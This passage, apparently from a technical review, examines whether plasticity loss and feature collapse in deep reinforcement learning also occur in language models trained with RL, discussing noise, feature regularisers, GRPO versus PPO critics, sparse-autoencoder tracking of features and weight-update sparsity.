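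### Noise and plasticity loss

Noise in the environment may also cause both degraded features and poor control. Bordne and Biedenkapp, also in October 2026, compared the average plasticity of SAC's critic during training with the agent's final score. On their four-legged running task, most agents that did no better than random play had lost nearly all their plasticity, and adding noise to the observations made this outcome more common. They conclude that noise and plasticity loss reinforce each other. Since the experimenters set the noise, plasticity loss can't increase it, so they must mean that noise speeds up plasticity loss, which then makes learning from noisy data even harder.

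The other two tasks fit this account less well. On the humanoid task, agents often failed with only mild plasticity loss, and some failed without noise. On the easiest task, a two-legged runner, noise left the critics more plastic on average, and agents with more plastic critics scored slightly worse. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise kept these agents from settling too early on simple behaviour. Plasticity can correlate with performance in either direction, like the properties Lyle and colleagues examined.

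A better test is whether protecting plasticity helps more as noise increases. The advantage of periodic resets over unmodified SAC grew with observation noise but not with action noise. Part of this growth could come from how Bordne and Biedenkapp normalised the scores. They divided each agent's lead over random play by the best method's lead at the same noise level. If the best method leads random play by 500 points without noise and by 250 with noise, a 50-point gap between two agents counts as 0.1 without noise and 0.2 with it. They chose this normalisation because they think a given gap matters more when every method scores low, but it means the relative advantage can grow even if the absolute advantage doesn't.

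Resets also worked better alone than with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise, although both methods are supposed to protect plasticity. Under the strongest action noise, the combination worked better. Bordne and Biedenkapp think the main danger in the hardest settings is exploding value estimates, which can ruin both plasticity and performance, but they acknowledge that they did not verify the proposed mechanism directly.

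### What else a feature regulariser changes

Interventions on features are better evidence than correlations, but a regulariser also adds its own gradient, which affects how the network learns from rewards. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the square root of its recent average square, so the added gradient can act like a lower learning rate. Suppose the policy loss produces gradients of about 1 for some weight, and a regulariser adds unrelated gradients of about 3. The average squared gradient rises from 1 to 10, so Adam divides by 3.16 instead of 1, and the policy loss moves the weight only 32 per cent as far at each step. If the learning rate had been too high, this alone could improve the agent's play.

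PFO restricts movement even more directly. If the policy loss pushes one of the inputs z with a constant force g, the penalty c(z − z_old)² stops it after a distance of g/(2c). With g = 1, that is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.05 for c = 10. Limiting how far the inputs can move also limits how far the policy can move, even if the rank stays the same. PFO has no term that rewards high rank, so features that had already collapsed would incur no penalty for staying that way. The absence of collapse could therefore come from better features, smaller changes to the policy, or both. Moalla and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, and fewer epochs delayed the collapse without any penalty on the features, so smaller or fewer updates might have achieved much of the same effect.

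The problem is different for SIGReg. In Saheb Pasand and colleagues' experiments, it raised rank, reduced dormancy and improved rewards together, though they don't explain the large fall in dormancy. In their theory, evenly spread features help by evening out the readout's learning speed, so a change in effective step sizes is how good features help rather than a competing explanation.

Sometimes an intervention removes a warning sign without fixing the cause, and the agent does not recover. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applied ReDo, which reinitialises dormant neurons, to BRO-net, a newer architecture with skip connections and layer normalisation. ReDo did not restore the agent's ability to learn. Dormancy had been a useful warning sign in older networks. The paper's explanation for ReDo's failure is that, in a network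 like BRO-net, low activation no longer identifies the units that have stopped learning.

Grieco and colleagues' study of σ included the kind of control experiment that the feature studies lack. They gave ordinary PPO one side effect of weight decay without the weight decay, and the benefit remained. The equivalent for PFO or SIGReg would be to give an unregularised agent the same sequence of update sizes as a regularised one. Until someone does this, the interventions support a causal role for features mainly at the extreme, where a policy can no longer tell states apart. In the much more common case, where a network has lost some of its rank but still distinguishes the states that matter, they show that regularisation can help, but not that better features are the reason.

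## Whether the claim holds for language models trained with reinforcement learning

Saheb Pasand and colleagues call non-stationarity a structural property of deep RL, but all their agents learned features and behaviour together, starting from random weights. A large language model already has useful features when RL begins, and can already write and solve problems. It learns these features during *pretraining*, when it is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This is supervised learning, because the text doesn't change and the right answer is the token that comes next.

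When a language model is trained with RL, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each new token is an action. The reward usually comes once, at the end. For a maths problem, a program might check the final answer and give 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

### Which drift remains

The data still drift, because the model trains on its own answers and each update changes the answers it writes next. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) calls this non-stationarity endogenous, meaning the learner causes it. The drift also changes which problems the model can learn from.

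This second effect comes from the way many algorithms score answers. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which is widely used, samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives each one the advantage

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation.) Later in training, six of the eight are correct, and the advantages are 0.25 and −0.75. Once all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the problem no longer produces a gradient. Meanwhile, a harder problem that used to get eight wrong answers may start to produce a gradient because the model now answers it correctly some of the time.

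GRPO has no value network, so it doesn't bootstrap. Its baseline shifts during training, but it is an average of rewards that the model actually received.

PPO trains a critic and can still bootstrap. As in PQN, a parameter λ sets how much the targets rely on rewards instead of estimates. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* why the usual setting of 0.95 works badly for long answers. Only 0.6 per cent of a reward at the end of an answer reaches a token 100 positions earlier, and the rest of that token's target comes from the critic's own predictions. They set λ to 1 for the critic, so that it learns from rewards alone, and kept 0.95 for the policy's advantages. They also trained the critic beforehand on answers from a fixed policy, a stage with no drift. Together, these changes raised PPO's score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0.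 *VAPO* (2025) uses the same two changes.

| Method | Signal that trains the policy | Targets that train the critic |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Rewards minus a shifting group average | No critic |
| PPO, λ below 1 throughout | Includes the critic's estimates | Include the critic's own estimates |
| PPO, λ = 1 for the critic only | Includes the critic's estimates | Rewards only, which shift as the policy improves |

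If bootstrapping makes features collapse, as Kumar and colleagues argue, GRPO avoids the main cause. But critics may become more common again as language models take on longer tasks. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO needed larger batches to match it on longer or more complex tasks. With large batches, GRPO often did better than PPO when PPO's advantages relied heavily on the critic, but only matched it when they relied on the critic lightly. This gives designers who bring back critics a reason to limit bootstrapping.

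### How far the features move

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a language model's features during RL in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, on maths problems for 600 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, for a total of 13 including the starting model.

The individual coordinates of a language model's internal vectors are hard to interpret, so Du and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 12,288 directions, and the autoencoder kept the 32 most active for each vector. Many directions respond to something recognisable, such as a paragraph break or an arithmetic operator.

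Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would number their directions arbitrarily, so direction 500 at step 0 would have nothing to do with direction 500 at step 600. Du and colleagues instead pooled the vectors from all the checkpoints, trained one autoencoder on the pool, froze it, and ran every checkpoint's vectors through it. They could then compare the active directions before and after training:

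overlap = (directions active in both models) / (directions active in either model)

In layer 27 of 28, the overlap with the starting model fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. For two sets of 32 directions, this means that about 27 stayed the same and 5 changed. Du and colleagues describe this as a turnover of about 28 per cent, which overstates the change because the denominator counts both the old and the new direction for each replacement.

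Du and colleagues measured how much the average activation along each direction changed between the first and last checkpoints, and found larger changes in later layers. The largest change was 0.013 in layers 6 and 13, 0.032 in layer 24 and 0.060 in layer 27. The pattern is more informative than the sizes, which are small compared with the changes of up to 0.81 in single directions that they found between different training runs.

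Most of the directions that became stronger concern layout, such as step breaks and the symbols around formulas. When Du and colleagues added these directions to the starting model's activations, without any RL, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent after RL. When format was ignored, the starting model got 27.5 per cent right and the RL model 30.8 per cent, so RL had mostly taught the model to present its answers in a form that the checker accepts.

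The study probably misses some of the drift. Du and colleagues recorded the vectors at the last token of the prompt, so their figures don't cover the features of the text the model writes, which is the part of the data that drifts. The autoencoder also left about half of the variance in the vectors unexplained. The learning rate decayed during the run, which made training level off early. When they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so the model had not finished learning at step 600.

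### How much of the network changes

RL also seems to leave most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL. Between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86 per cent were unchanged. The changes occurred in nearly all layers, and the change to each weight matrix had almost full rank, so it was not limited to a few directions.

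Mukherjee and colleagues think reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged mainly because the model trains on text it was already likely to write. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7 per cent unchanged. *RL's Razor* (2025) similarly finds that on-policy training keeps a model's outputs closer to the original model's. On-policy training makes the data drift, but in language models it also seems to keep each change small.

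Much of the apparent stability comes from rounding, though. Language models usually compute with a 16-bit number format that can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 to register, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction at a typical learning rate of 0.000003. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 per cent of weights receive a gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent have the same rounded value afterwards. *RL's Razor* reports that training with 32-bit numbers instead gave identical performance and left no weights unchanged.

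In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the unchanged weights again with a method that allows for rounding, and found that RL left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged. Five of the models started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model. The unchanged share was 46 to 54 per cent in three of them and 36 to 38 per cent in the other two, which came from a project that trained for more than 3,000 steps. Those two also trained on more varied problems, so longer training may not be the only reason for the difference. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms that RL changes fewer weights than supervised training at 16-bit precision, and that the number of changed weights grows as training continues.

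The count of unchanged weights is therefore weak evidence about the features. Another, more relevant result from Zhu and colleagues is that RL largely preserved the singular values of the pretrained weight matrices and rotated their strongest directions less than supervised fine-tuning did. Those directions influence a layer's output the most, so this suggests that much of the pretrained representation survives RL.

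### Few direct tests of lasting damage

A network can lose plasticity even if its features have changed only a little, and very few studies test for this in language models trained with RL. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines plasticity loss in models trained to predict natural-language text, not in models trained with RL. A direct test would put one copy of a pretrained model through a long RL run, then train it and an untouched copy on the same new task. The untouched copy is a better comparison than a network with random weights, which would do far worse on almost any language task.

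In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured effective rank while using RL to train a model with 4 billion weights to operate simple web pages. Before this training, the model already completed 49.1 per cent of its test episodes.

| Learning rate | Success after GRPO | Effective rank of the late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 52.7% (no clear change) | Not the cause of any failure |
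| 0.00001 | 33.3% | Collapsed |
| 0.00002 | 0% | As high as before, or higher |

At the middle learning rate, restoring either the original attention or feedforward blocks repaired the agent, so changes inside the network had caused the failure. Features can collapse in a language model even without bootstrapped targets. But whether this happened depended on the learning rate, and gradually raising and then lowering the rate prevented the complete failure. This fits the view that drift is harmless as long as the network stays trainable.

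Rank was also an unreliable sign of health. It stayed high in the agent that failed completely, and it no longer tracked performance in a model with 8 billion weights. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, found an even clearer mismatch in supervised training. A language model trained repeatedly on the same eight examples ended with a 75 per cent higher loss on new text than a healthy model, yet its effective rank was nearly twice as high.

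*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that during long RL runs, a language model sometimes stopped improving or its programming scores suddenly dropped. Learning resumed after a reset of the optimiser's running averages and the *reference policy*, an earlier copy of the model from which a penalty discourages it from moving too far. The model kept its trained weights, which is evidence against severe plasticity loss, because a network that could no longer learn would have needed new ones.

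Huang, Jiang and Kakade (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer an explanation for stalled progress that doesn't involve features. Training can make the best answers so unlikely that the model almost never samples them. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 answers contains it only 1.6 per cent of the time. In their theory, repeatedly resetting the reference policy to the latest model reduces this problem. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a related effect of data drift. Because the model trains on its own answers, it mostly reinforces its success on problems it could already solve, and it can lose the ability to solve others.

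### Early separation or too little training

The small changes could mean that pretraining has largely separated representation from control. Du and colleagues looked at 29 maths problems that a pretrained model got wrong with its most likely answer but got right after RL. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the original model, it solved all 29. RL had made good answers more likely, apparently without needing many new features.

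Pretraining separates representation learning from control in time, but the policy loss still reaches every layer and can damage them, as it did in the web agent. Pretraining text also contains many solutions written by people, so the model learned its features partly from successful behaviour, as an encoder pretrained on demonstrations does.

RL runs on language models may also have been too short for the problem to appear. An Atari agent that plays for ten million steps and updates every fourth step makes 2.5 million updates, compared with 600 for Du and colleagues' main run and about 8,000 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because one step on a language model can use hundreds of long answers. Mukherjee and colleagues doubt that their models were undertrained, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had many unchanged weights after about 8,000 steps. Rounding weakens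 that argument, because a 16-bit weight can appear unchanged after many small updates.

Pretraining is the better-supported explanation for tasks the model can already partly do, but it is less convincing for new kinds of tasks. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study how far a model's written reasoning departs from human language. They prove that rewarding only the final answer sets no limit on this departure, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. The proof does not show how much drift usually occurs, but in their experiments the language drifted more under RL than under supervised training when the original model could not already produce the required behaviour. Because the model trains on its own text during RL, this drift also changes its training data.

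Pretraining may not be the only reason features stay stable, because GRPO also removes bootstrapping. Du and colleagues and Gan and colleagues both measured features under GRPO, on tasks their models could partly do from the start. Their results don't cover long training runs on unfamiliar tasks with a critic that learns from its own estimates, which is the case most like training a game agent.
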